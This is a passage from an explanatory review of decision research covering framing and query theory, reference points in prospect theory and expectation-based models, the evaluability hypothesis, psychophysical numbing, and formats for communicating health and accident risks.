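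*Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments* (Wall, Crookes and colleagues, 2020) applied this to the disease problem. Participants typed their thoughts one at a time before choosing, then marked which option each thought supported. People who read the "saved" version listed more reasons for the sure option than people who read the "die" version, and tended to list them earlier. People whose reasons favoured an option were also more likely to choose it.

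That could simply mean that people decide first and then write down a justification. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which they told 534 people which option to argue for first. Half had to follow the natural order for their version, starting with the sure option if they had read "saved" and with the gamble if they had read "die". The rest did the opposite.

| Order of reasons | Effect of the wording (log odds) | "Saved" wording multiplies the odds of choosing the sure option by |
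|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1.76 | 5.8 |
| Reversed | 0.70 | 2.0 |

The researchers assigned the order, so this is evidence that the order of reasons affects the choice. They got almost the same result with a more emotional version of the problem, in which the victims were children with Ebola and the page included a photograph. Participants also rated feelings such as fear and sadness before and after choosing, and changes in those ratings didn't predict their choices.

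*A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combined 27 papers on risky choices, choices between sooner and later rewards, and choices between options with several features. It measured effects with *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The frame had a modest effect on the order in which reasons came to mind (*d* = 0.34). When researchers changed that order, the frame's effect on people's choices fell from *d* = 0.92 to *d* = 0.39.

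The remaining effect is clearly above zero, with a 95% range from 0.25 to 0.53. Wall and colleagues had expected some effect to remain in their own experiments, because people can't fully suppress the thoughts that a frame brings to mind. Someone told to start with the gamble may still be thinking about the people the sure option would save. The remaining effect could also come from something other than the order of reasons, and these experiments can't separate the two explanations.

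Query theory and prospect theory can both be right, because they explain different things. Prospect theory's value function predicts what people will choose once they have a reference point, but it doesn't describe the thoughts that lead to the choice. Composto and colleagues suggest that query theory may describe those thoughts, including the ones behind loss aversion. If so, the weight a person gives to losses may depend partly on what they think of first, rather than being a fixed trait. A council that wanted residents to consider its road plan more fairly could then ask them to write down the case for the less obvious option before they vote.

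## Which reference point people use

Prospect theory can predict a choice only after someone specifies the reference point. Someone who starts from $0 will tend to prefer a sure $100 to an even chance of $200 or nothing, but someone who was counting on $200 sees the $100 as a loss and will tend to gamble. A researcher who picks the reference point after seeing the choice can explain either one.

*Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?* (Heffetz and List, 2011) calls prospect theory "practically unfalsifiable" unless it specifies where the reference point comes from. The problem was known before prospect theory existed, since Harry Markowitz wrote in 1952 that a formula for people's "customary wealth" would be convenient but that he didn't have one (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, 2020, *Searching for the Reference Point*).

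The main candidates for the reference point are what people have now (the status quo), what they expected to get, a goal they set themselves, and the largest amount they can be sure of getting. Economists call the last one MaxMin because it is the maximum of the options' minimum results.

### Six rules and a week's pay

Baillon and colleagues illustrate the rules with a choice between two gambles. Gamble A pays 100 or nothing, with equal chances. Gamble B pays 75 with a 25% chance and 25 otherwise. The worst result is 0 with A and 25 with B, so someone who follows MaxMin takes the larger, 25, as the reference point and sees 75 and 100 as gains and 0 as a loss. A bolder person might follow MinMax, which uses the smaller of the gambles' best results, 100 and 75.

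The reference point can decide which gamble looks better. These values come from the 1992 formula, using the stated probabilities.

| Reference point | Value of A | Value of B | Better gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (status quo) | 28.8 | 23.9 | A |
| 25 (MaxMin) | 3.2 | 7.8 | B |
| 75 (MinMax) | −41.8 | −52.8 | A |

To find out which rules people follow, the researchers asked 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova to make 70 choices of this kind. Each person had a one-in-three chance of playing one of their choices for real money. Those who did won an average of 330 lei, more than half the average weekly wage, and two won about a week's pay. Nobody can observe a reference point directly, so the researchers estimated which of six rules best explained each person's choices. At the same time, they estimated how strongly each person weighted losses and distorted probabilities.

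| Rule | Reference point in the example | Estimated share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 30% |
| MaxMin | 25 | 30% |
| MinMax | 75 | 10% |
| Most likely result | 25 | 1% |
| Average result of each gamble | 50 for A, 37.5 for B | 6% |
| Each gamble's whole range of results | 0 or 100 for A, 25 or 75 for B | 20% |

The paper concludes that over 60% of people use the status quo or MaxMin as their reference point. It also concludes that no more than 20% use one of the two expectation rules (the last two in the table), although the separate estimates for those rules add up to 26%.

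The six rules seem to cover most of what these people did. When the researchers predicted the answers to each question from the answers to the others, they were right about 70% of the time. They could hardly have done much better, because people who saw the same question twice gave the same answer only 69% of the time. The estimated share of people using each rule is less certain. When the researchers assumed that people using the expectation rules don't distort probabilities, the estimate for the whole-range rule fell to 10% and the one for MaxMin rose to 44%.

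MaxMin may also work less well outside the laboratory. No result in the experiment had a probability below 5%, and Baillon and colleagues doubt whether people would still base their reference point on the worst result if it were extremely unlikely. Most road plans have some tiny chance of a disaster, but probably few residents use that as their reference point. The experiment also left out goals as possible reference points, because researchers can't work them out from the amounts and probabilities on the screen.

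### A theory of expectations

The best-known attempt to fix the reference point in advance is Kőszegi and Rabin's *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006). They propose that people compare outcomes with what they recently expected. They argue partly that most experiments can't distinguish expectations from the status quo, since people who have just received a mug expect to keep it. The two differ when somebody expects a painful dental procedure and then learns that it isn't necessary. The news feels like a gain, although the status quo hasn't changed.

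In the model, a person's utility from an outcome *c* with reference point *r* is

*u*(*c* | *r*) = *m*(*c*) + the sum over all goods *k* of μ(*m*ₖ(*c*ₖ) − *m*ₖ(*r*ₖ))

Here *m* is the ordinary satisfaction from having something, which doesn't depend on any reference point. The function μ adds the feeling of gain or loss, separately for each good, such as money or shoes. In the simplest version, μ(*x*) = η*x* for gains and ηλ*x* for losses. The number η sets how much gains and losses matter compared with ordinary satisfaction, and λ is above 1 if losses weigh more than gains.

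When people are unsure what will happen, the reference point is the whole set of possibilities. Suppose a man expected an even chance of $0 or $100 and receives $50. He gains 50 compared with $0 and loses 50 compared with $100. If η = 1 and λ = 2, the loss counts as 100. Each comparison gets half the weight, so his utility is 50 + 25 − 50 = 25.

Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people form expectations by correctly predicting their own behaviour. They call a plan a "personal equilibrium" if someone who expects to follow it would want to follow it. For example, a shopper values a pair of shoes at $100, and the shoes cost $120, again with η = 1 and λ = 2.

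| | Utility from buying | Utility from not buying |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper expected to buy | 100 − 120 = −20 | 120 − 200 = −80 |
| Shopper expected not to buy | −20 + 100 − 240 = −160 | 0 |

The shopper who expected to buy the shoes will buy them, because going home without them would feel like a loss, while the one who expected not to buy won't, because paying would feel like losing the money. With these numbers, both plans are self-fulfilling at any price from $67 to $150, so the theory still leaves some freedom in choosing the reference point. Kőszegi and Rabin remove it with a second rule that people choose whichever self-fulfilling plan makes them happiest, which here is not buying.

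### Mugs, pens and tables of zeros

Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, tested the theory with a deliberately pointless job. Students counted the zeros in tables of 150 digits for 20 cents a table and could stop whenever they liked. Each student then had an even chance of receiving those earnings or a fixed payment, €3 for one group and €7 for the other. Students couldn't change the fixed payment, so it shouldn't affect their effort if their reference point is the status quo. But a student who compares each result with the other possible one can avoid disappointment by stopping when the earnings equal the fixed payment.

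Students offered €7 did work longer, and many stopped at exactly the amount of their fixed payment. However, Heffetz (2018) reports in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?* that a repetition with 318 people found an effect 36% as large, which could have been due to chance. Heffetz also points out that students who saw only one fixed payment might have taken it as a hint about how much work was appropriate. A later experiment avoided this by showing everyone the same two payments, $0 and $14, and changing only their probabilities. Effort fell sharply when the chance of $14 rose from one in eight to two in eight, then recovered at three in eight. Heffetz knows of no model that explains this.

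Other researchers tested the theory by letting people exchange one object for another. People tend to keep whatever they are given, which economists call the endowment effect. If they do this because they expect to keep it, the effect should be weaker among those who expect to be able to trade. Ericson and Fuster (2011), in *Expectations as Endowments*, gave people a mug and told them their chance of being allowed to exchange it for a pen. Among those with a 10% chance, 77% chose to keep the mug, compared with 43% of those with a 90% chance. That supports the theory, but only 45 people took part. An earlier version with 63 people, in which nobody saw the coin toss that set their chance, gave the opposite result, with 38% of the low-chance group choosing to keep the mug, compared with 71% of the high-chance group. Those people may have taken a low chance of trading as a sign that the mug was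 worth less than the pen.

Heffetz and List assigned 102 people a mug or a pen by coin toss, without telling them that they owned it. Some had a 99% chance of having to take the assigned object, and others had a 1% chance. Being assigned the mug instead of the pen raised the share of people choosing the mug by 8 percentage points in the 99% group and 17 points in the 1% group. The theory predicts a larger effect in the 99% group. A second experiment with 434 people found little effect of any kind. *Randomizing Endowments* (Cerulli-Harms, Goette and Sprenger, 2019) reports similar tests with 930 people, which found only tentative support for the theory.

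Heffetz suspected that people in some of these experiments understood the probabilities without getting used to them. In two new experiments, everyone passed a quiz about the probabilities. Many then rolled a die 18 times and coloured in a box after each roll to see how often the number that mattered to them came up. The table combines these experiments with earlier ones of the same design, 822 people in all. It shows how much being given an object raised the share of people who chose it, in percentage points.

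| | People who would probably get their choice | People who would probably have to keep the object |
|---|---|---|
| No practice, or practice with irrelevant odds | 21 | 7 |
| Practice with the relevant odds | 2 | 20 |

The theory predicts that the effect will be at least as large in the right-hand column, but this was true only after relevant practice. Heffetz then added similar exercises to the job of counting zeros in two more experiments, and they made no clear difference. Practice may help turn expectations into a reference point, but it isn't a reliable way to do so yet.

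In the Moldovan experiment, Baillon and colleagues tested whether people use the gamble in front of them as its own reference point, within seconds of first seeing it. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, the reference point comes from beliefs that people have held for a while. In one of their examples, someone who learns that a long-expected $100 isn't coming still feels the loss five minutes later. Someone facing 70 unfamiliar gambles in half an hour has little time to form expectations, so the small share for the expectation rules is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks.

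### People who care more about gains

All of these tests assumed that everybody weights losses more than gains. On average people do, but *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) measured each person's weighting separately and found that many don't. Its two experiments had 1,524 participants. Of those who could be classified, 29% weighted gains more than losses in the first experiment and 24% in the second.

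The theory predicts opposite behaviour from the two groups. In the second experiment, each of 1,024 people received an object, such as a picnic mat, and could ask to exchange it for another, such as a thermos. Some knew they would get whatever they asked for. The rest knew that if they asked to keep their object, there was a 50% chance that the experimenter would swap it anyway, while asking to exchange it guaranteed them the other object. Somebody who hates losses dislikes the uncertainty of asking to keep their object, because either result means missing the other one. The theory predicts that a person with λ = 2 facing a possible swap will ask to keep the mat only if it is worth at least three times as much to them as the thermos. A person with λ = 0.5 enjoys the uncertainty and should ask to keep the mat even if it is worth only 60% as much as the thermos.

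The threat of a forced swap had no effect on average, with about 38% of people asking to exchange either way. Anyone who assumed that everyone was loss-averse would have concluded that the theory had failed. But the researchers had already estimated each person's loss aversion (λ) from how strongly they preferred an object they had been given in an earlier round, which used a different pair of objects. The estimates below come from a straight line the researchers fitted to the results.

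| λ | Predicted effect of the threat on requests to exchange | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Fewer | 23 points fewer |
| 1 | None | 12 points fewer |
| 1.5 | More | 1 point fewer |
| 2 | More | 10 points more |
| 2.5 | More | 21 points more |

In the other experiment, 500 people copied blurry Greek text for money. They had an even chance of being paid for their work, and otherwise received either $20 or nothing, regardless of what they did. They offered to do about 26% more work when the $20 was likely than when it was unlikely, and the increase was larger for more loss-averse people.

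Campos-Mercade and colleagues conclude that the earlier tests gave mixed results because they combined people who react in opposite ways, rather than because expectations are the wrong reference point. This explains an average effect of zero well, like the one in their own exchange experiment. It explains the contrast between Ericson and Fuster's result and Heffetz and List's less well, unless participants in the two studies weighted losses very differently, which nobody measured at the time. It also doesn't explain why rolling a die should matter.

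Their data don't fit the theory completely either. In the exchange experiment, the effect changed direction at a λ of about 1.5 instead of the predicted 1. In the copying experiment, people who cared more about gains should have offered less work when the $20 was likely, but on average they offered slightly more. λ is also a less stable trait than the theory suggests. The researchers measured it again in the copying experiment, using gambles, and the two measurements had a correlation of only 0.09. Taking λ into account still explained only 2% of the variation in who asked to exchange. The researchers think the status quo, attention and other influences probably matter as well.

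### Goals and windfalls

A goal differs from an expectation because people can aim for something they don't think they will achieve. Marathon runners are convenient to study because they often have a goal time, and their finishing times show exactly how far they missed it. In 2017 Eric Allen and colleagues examined almost ten million finishing times and found that they bunch just below round numbers such as four hours. This is partly because runners close to such a time push harder near the end. Official pacemakers and qualifying times for other races didn't explain the pattern.

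Bunching shows that runners care about the round number, but it doesn't show how they feel about missing it. In a study published in 2018, Alex Markle and colleagues asked runners about their goals and their satisfaction. Missing a goal reduced satisfaction by more than beating it by the same margin increased it, partly because satisfaction jumped at the goal itself. Runners' previous times also affected their satisfaction, so a person can have two reference points for one race. For example, a runner who finishes in 4:00 may have missed a goal of 3:55 but beaten a previous best of 4:10.

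Even the status quo can be ambiguous after a windfall. Suppose a gambler has just won $30 and can now bet $9 on a coin toss. If they have already absorbed the win, they see a possible gain of $9 and a possible loss of $9. The 1992 formula values that bet at −4.3, so they should refuse it. If their reference point is still the money they arrived with, they see a choice between a sure gain of $30 and an even chance of gaining $21 or $39, and the bet is worth only 0.1 less than the sure gain. Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson found in 1990 that an earlier win can make people more willing to gamble. They called this the house money effect, after gamblers who say they are playing with the casino's money.

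### Do people adopt the baseline they are given?

Surveys that ask what people would pay for a cleaner environment depend on which reference point respondents use. Maguire and colleagues found that most of these surveys use today's conditions as the baseline. Some respondents replace the survey's forecasts with their own.

A respondent can believe a baseline without using it as a reference point. Suppose people can see 3 metres down into a lake, and survey respondents read that visibility will fall to 1 metre without a clean-up plan and stay at 3 metres with it. Suppose also that a respondent values each metre gained at $10 and each metre lost at twice that.

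| What the respondent does with the forecast | Reference point | How the plan looks | Most they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't believe it | 3 metres | It changes nothing | $0 |
| Believes it and judges from it | 1 metre | A gain of 2 metres | $20 |
| Believes it but judges from today | 3 metres | It prevents a loss of 2 metres | $40 |

All three respondents could correctly repeat the forecast if asked. A question about what they think will happen to the lake would identify the one who doesn't believe the forecast, but it wouldn't distinguish the other two, who expect the same future and differ only in the baseline they compare it with.

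Using today's conditions as the survey's baseline avoids the problem of respondents not believing the baseline, but they may then offer to pay for improvements that would happen without the plan.

Heffetz's experiments suggest that people can understand a baseline without adopting it. More than nine in ten participants in the two exchange experiments answered the questions about probabilities correctly at the first attempt, yet those who then practised with irrelevant odds didn't choose as the theory predicts. The experiments differ greatly from a survey about paying for a lake plan, because participants chose between a water bottle and a chocolate bar, and their baseline was a probability rather than a forecast. But survey respondents usually get less help than Heffetz's participants did, often a paragraph and a chart. Survey designers could test whether that is enough by giving randomly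 assigned groups different forecasts for the lake without the plan, while keeping the result with the plan the same. If the groups offer the same amount on average, the stated baseline probably had little influence on their answers.

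## How comparisons make a number look large or small

Someone who reads that people can see 3 metres down into a lake may not know whether that is good. Psychologists call how easily people can judge a value on its own its evaluability. The evaluability hypothesis predicts that a feature that is hard to judge alone will influence people's judgement more when they see two options side by side.

### Two dictionaries

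In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and planning to spend between $10 and $50. Some students saw one of two dictionaries, and others saw both.

| Entries | Condition | Average offer, seen alone | Average offer, seen together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 | Torn cover, otherwise like new | $20 | $27 |

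Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. Students who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries, and they offered more for it. The $4 gap between offers from students who saw only one dictionary could be due to chance, but the reversal between the two columns is too large for that.

Like a rival product, an average or a range can make a number meaningful. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score from an unfamiliar exam, and some also learned either the average score or the best and worst scores.

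| What students knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Students who knew only the average sorted the scores into good and bad, and saw little difference between 1,300 and 1,400. Those who knew the range made much finer distinctions. In a related experiment, students priced two CD players, one with less distortion and one that held more discs. As with the dictionaries, their preference reversed between separate and joint viewing. When they also learned the usual range of distortion, they offered more for the low-distortion player in both cases. An analyst with only one plan to show could therefore help readers by giving the usual range for similar plans.

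### What later experiments found

Recent replications support the change in weight more strongly than they support the full reversal. In *Choice Bracketing revisited*, Wong and Feldman (2025) repeated another of Hsee's 1996 experiments, this time with 896 Americans. Participants proposed salaries for two programmers, one with better grades and one with more experience in an unfamiliar programming language.

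| Candidate | 1996, alone | 1996, together | 2025, alone | 2025, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 programs written, grade average 4.9 out of 5 | $32,700 | $31,200 | $89,400 | $89,000 |
| 70 programs written, grade average 3.0 out of 5 | $26,800 | $33,200 | $78,900 | $88,000 |

The 2025 salaries are approximate because participants chose from an 11-step scale. In both experiments, comparing the candidates side by side raised the experienced candidate's salary by thousands of dollars. In 2025 this closed most of the gap, but the experienced candidate's salary was still lower. The experienced candidate came out ahead in 1996, though that lead could have been due to chance.

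People sometimes value a smaller amount more highly than a larger one when they judge each separately. In one experiment in Hsee (1998), people who saw a single serving of ice cream offered more for 7 ounces overflowing a small cup than for 8 ounces in a partly filled large cup. People who saw both servings offered more for the 8 ounces. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated three of the 1998 experiments with 403 people. In all three, people again preferred less when they judged the options separately. The preference for more in side-by-side comparisons was weaker than before, and in one of two tests it was too small to distinguish from zero.

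Comparing options side by side doesn't always make judgements more accurate. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, describes a 2021 experiment about how happy an author would be after selling 80, 160 or 240 books. People who compared the scenarios overestimated the differences in happiness, relative to the ratings of people who considered only one scenario. As in the original research, they didn't overestimate the difference when the scenarios differed in kind rather than amount. The replication covered two experiments, and the atlas records its overall outcome as mixed. A home buyer who compares two houses may likewise pay a lot for a slightly bigger kitchen and never notice the difference after moving in.

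The home buyer will live in only one of the houses, but a council choosing a road plan has to compare totals. If one plan leads to 60 deaths and another to 50, the ten lives matter even if no resident sees both numbers.

### Saving more people or a larger share

Saving a given number of people can seem to matter more when fewer people are in danger, just as 7 ounces of ice cream looks generous in a small cup. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues call this "psychophysical numbing", after the finding that people notice a small change in brightness more easily in dim light.

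Their explanation uses the value function from prospect theory, in which each additional loss matters a little less than the one before. Suppose one programme cuts the deaths in a disaster from 2,000 to 1,000 and another cuts them from 99,000 to 98,000. With the exponent of 0.88 estimated in 1992, the first programme is worth about 1.7 times as much as the second, although both save 1,000 people.

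The researchers tested this with students who read about Rwandan refugees dying of waterborne disease. In one experiment, 54 students rated aid programmes against unrelated projects, such as road repairs. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students rated the programme in the smaller camp more highly. When the researchers asked directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 14% preferred the larger camp and 42% had no preference.

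In a second experiment, 162 students considered sending a plane with equipment that would purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day.

| Camp | Average benefit rating, 0 to 8 | Share of decisions to send the plane |
|---|---|---|
| 11,000 refugees | 6.5 | 93% |
| 250,000 refugees | 4.5 | 59% |

These figures leave out the 17% of students who wrongly thought that the plane would save substantially more people in the small camp.

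Only one student in the first experiment mentioned the risk of riots over scarce water in a large camp, which would be a good reason to prefer the small one. Faster spread of disease in a large camp would be another good reason, but several of the students who mentioned contagion used it as an argument for helping the large camp.

*Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated both experiments with a total of 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The plane experiment replicated twice. The other experiment failed to replicate three times, and each time people preferred to save lives in the *larger* camp. Ziano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including how people compared the programmes.

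The way the plane experiment presented its numbers may also have affected the result. Each scenario told students how much the plane would raise the share of the camp's water need being met, such as from 5% to 50% or from 5% to 7%. The figure of 1,500 lives came earlier, in the introduction. Students may therefore have judged the plane by its percentages partly because those were the numbers in front of them. If so, the result is evidence that people use the most convenient number, more than evidence of a general law about how they value lives.

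Other research suggests that people find shares easier to judge than totals. Erlandsson (2023), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, ran ten studies with 9,187 people and found that, of the features tested, the proportion of people rescued was the easiest to judge in isolation. Readers can tell that 90% is most of a group, but saving 4,500 lives could be a good or bad result depending on how many were at risk. *Pseudoinefficacy*, a paper on why people feel less satisfaction from helping when they learn of others they can't help, adds that a high proportion makes help seem effective.

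A third experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues shows how much the question matters. The researchers asked 165 students how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million, for diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 or 290,000 people a year. About 65% of the students required more lives to be saved when the disease killed more people, with median answers of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, and their median answer was only 100.

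The same students then ranked three treatments side by side.

| Deaths without the treatment | Deaths with it | Lives saved | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67% |
| 160,000 | 145,000 | 15,000 | 9% |
| 290,000 | 270,000 | 20,000 | 7% |

Most participants now ranked the treatments by lives saved, and only about 16% ranked them by share. The second task made comparison easier and also stated how many people each treatment would save, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

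Donors also rely on easily judged information when they see one option, and on more important information when they can compare two. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* describes an experiment with a more effective charity and a less effective one that spent less on administration. Among people who saw only one charity, those shown the less effective one gave 63% more on average. People who saw both gave about three times as much to the more effective one. The experiment had just over a hundred participants, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, but their direction fits the evaluability hypothesis.

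### One treatment, three descriptions

Suppose a drug lowers the ten-year risk of stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Its maker can describe this result in three ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk reduction | (2 − 1) / 2 | The risk is 50% lower |
| Absolute risk reduction | 0.2% − 0.1% | The risk is 0.1 percentage points lower |
| Number needed to treat | 1 / 0.001 | For every 1,000 people treated, one avoids a stroke |

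A relative reduction sounds the most impressive because it leaves out the starting risk. A 50% reduction could mean that a drug lowers a risk from 200 in 1,000 to 100 in 1,000, which spares one person for every 10 treated.

An advertisement can make a drug look better by giving its benefits as relative changes and its harms as absolute changes. If a drug lowered the risk of stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 but raised the risk of serious bleeding from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, it would cause as many bleeds as it prevented strokes. The advertisement could still truthfully claim that the drug "halves the risk of stroke" and increases serious bleeding "by only 0.1 percentage points".

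A relative figure can also make a small danger frightening. In 1995 British regulators warned that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) explains that the risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and the paper cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. Pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than those pills did, so women who compared the new pills only with older ones missed an important baseline.

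### What reviews of these formats found

Elie Akl and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of such descriptions for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, in *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (2011). The table gives differences measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. A positive number means the format named first scored higher.

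| Formats compared | Understanding | How large the benefit seemed | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative against absolute reduction | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Relative reduction against number needed to treat | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Absolute reduction against number needed to treat | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

In the studies Akl and colleagues reviewed, people understood relative and absolute reductions in risk about equally well, but found relative ones more persuasive. The number needed to treat was the hardest to understand. The studies mostly used hypothetical decisions, and none measured what patients went on to do, so the reviewers couldn't say which format helps people make choices that fit their own values.

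The review also found that people understood natural frequencies better than percentages, by 0.69 standard deviations. Natural frequencies are counts of people from a single group, and are especially useful for explaining medical tests. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result to 9% of healthy people. Few readers can work out from these percentages how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease. In a group of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, as do about 89 of the 990 healthy people. So only 9 of the 98 people who test positive have the disease.

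*Evidence-Based Risk Communication*, a newer synthesis by Daniella Zipkin and colleagues (2014), found that people were more accurate with absolute than relative risk reductions, and less likely to be swayed towards accepting a treatment. Bar charts and grids of small figures also improved understanding. For single risks, the evidence on whether "1 in 5" is clearer than "20%" was inconclusive. This is compatible with the Cochrane result, because natural frequencies change the format and also leave the reader less to calculate.

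*Making Numbers Meaningful*, a series of reviews that Jessica Ancker, Brian Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues published in 2025, sorts the evidence by what readers have to do with a number. This is better than looking for a single best format, because a format can help with one task and hinder another. A patient deciding whether to take the stroke drug needs to know the absolute risks with and without it, while a health service can multiply the number needed to treat by the cost per patient to find the cost of preventing one stroke. If 1,000 people must be treated at $50 each, that cost is $50,000.

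### Putting a number in perspective

In *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News* (2016), Pablo Barrio, Daniel Goldstein and Jake Hofman tested a simple way to explain unfamiliar numbers in the news. They had online workers write "perspectives", short sentences that compare a measurement from a news article with something familiar. One described 300 million firearms as about one for every person in the United States.

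They then ran three randomised online experiments with more than 3,200 participants in total, who read news extracts with or without perspectives. Perspectives substantially improved participants' ability to recall the numbers, estimate missing ones and detect numbers that the researchers had altered. With the firearms, for instance, a reader who remembers "about one each" can reconstruct the total from the population, and will probably notice that a misprint of 3 billion would mean about nine guns per person.

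In a follow-up, *To Put That in Perspective* (2018), Christopher Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein tested what makes a good comparison, using the size and population of places. An unfamiliar area might be described as "about the size of Texas". In experiments with more than 1,000 people, some of the benefit of these comparisons lasted six weeks.

Unlike the questions in these tests, whether a number feels appropriately large has no right answer. A $1 billion cut in US government spending comes to about $3 per American. The same money would pay 10,000 teachers $100,000 each for a year. Either comparison could help readers remember the figure and notice a missing zero, but a supporter of the cut would probably choose the first and an opponent the second. Better recall therefore doesn't show that a perspective is fair.

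### Reactors and meteorites

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 made a notorious comparison of this kind. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had estimated the chance of serious accidents by tracing the combinations of failures that could cause them. The study's executive summary compared the results with the risks of other disasters. For 100 operating reactors, it put the chance of an accident killing at least 1,000 people at one in a million per year, the same as for a meteorite strike that deadly.

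The comparison had at least three faults. It counted only people who would die soon after an accident. For the worst accident it considered, the study estimated about 3,300 such deaths, but also around 45,000 from cancer over the following decades. The comparison also gave readers little idea of how uncertain the estimates were. Finally, it set reactors against meteorites, when a comparison with coal would have been more useful to someone deciding whether to build a nuclear plant.

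The commission asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the panel praised the general method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The panel couldn't tell whether the estimated accident probabilities were too high or too low. It also said that the summary described the study poorly and had lent itself to misuse. In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk estimate as reliable.

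Regulators kept using comparisons. In 1986 the commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for people living near a plant. A separate goal applied the same percentage to deaths from cancer. Having separate goals avoids one of the earlier faults, because a low risk of immediate death can't hide a higher risk of cancer. The comparisons also serve as limits, not just as reassurance.

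Writers can't easily predict whether a comparison will seem reasonable. In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual for managers of chemical plants that ranked risk comparisons from most to least acceptable. Two years later, Emilie Roth and colleagues asked members of the public to rate 14 of the manual's examples, and the ratings did not match the predicted order. Organisations should therefore test a risk comparison on readers before using it.

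### Choosing a format

The evidence supports using different formats for different purposes. The recommendation for two or more plans depends partly on the value judgement that a life counts the same in a large group as in a small one.

| What the reader has to do | Suitable format |
|---|---|
| Decide whether to have a treatment | Absolute risks with and without it, over the same period and out of the same number of people |
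| Apply a trial result to patients with different starting risks | Relative reduction, together with each patient's starting risk |
| Understand a test result | Natural frequencies |
| Choose between plans that save lives | Totals for every plan, side by side |
| Judge one unfamiliar measurement | The usual range or a typical value |
| Remember a large number or notice an error in it | A perspective sentence with a familiar comparison |

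A relative reduction applies to patients at different levels of risk only if the treatment cuts risk by the same proportion at each level. If the stroke drug halves everyone's risk, it prevents a stroke in 1 of every 1,000 people whose starting risk is 2 in 1,000, and in 20 of every 1,000 whose starting risk is 40 in 1,000. A doctor who knew only the first figure would badly underestimate the drug's benefit to the second group.

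## When a reference point should count

If a patient would accept an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it, but refuse when told that 10% die, the patient seems to be making a mistake. These choices violate description invariance, the rule that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice.

1. Preferences should depend on outcomes and how likely they are.
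2. Describing an option in different but equivalent words doesn't change its outcomes.
3. So choices shouldn't change with the description.

If this is right, reference dependence is an error whenever a writer can move the reference point just by rewording. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) think the rule often fails, though they note in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that many decision researchers regard it as "normatively unassailable".

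### Losses that are also outcomes

Suppose two towns now each have a bus every 20 minutes. The buses used to run every 10 minutes in the first town and every 30 in the second. People in the first town may have chosen their homes and jobs because of the more frequent service, and some of them now have to buy a car. If the council had promised to keep the service, it has also broken its word. These are outcomes of the cut, so someone who thinks only outcomes matter can still judge the two towns differently. But an analyst should count them only once. Adding up the cost of the cars and then doubling the total because people are loss-averse could count the same harm twice.

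If a choice disappoints people, their disappointment is one of its consequences. Bostrom and Ord (2006) agree in *The Reversal Test* that emotional reactions should be counted, but point out that a decision-maker can misjudge how strong they will be. In one test of the endowment effect they describe, students were randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar, and about 90% declined to swap it for the other. The students may have become attached to their gifts, which needn't be irrational.

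Attachment is a less likely explanation for the results of a survey of electricity customers in California. One group had much more reliable service than the other, and both chose among six combinations of reliability and price.

| Present service | Chose to keep it | Chose the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable | 60.2% | 5.7% |
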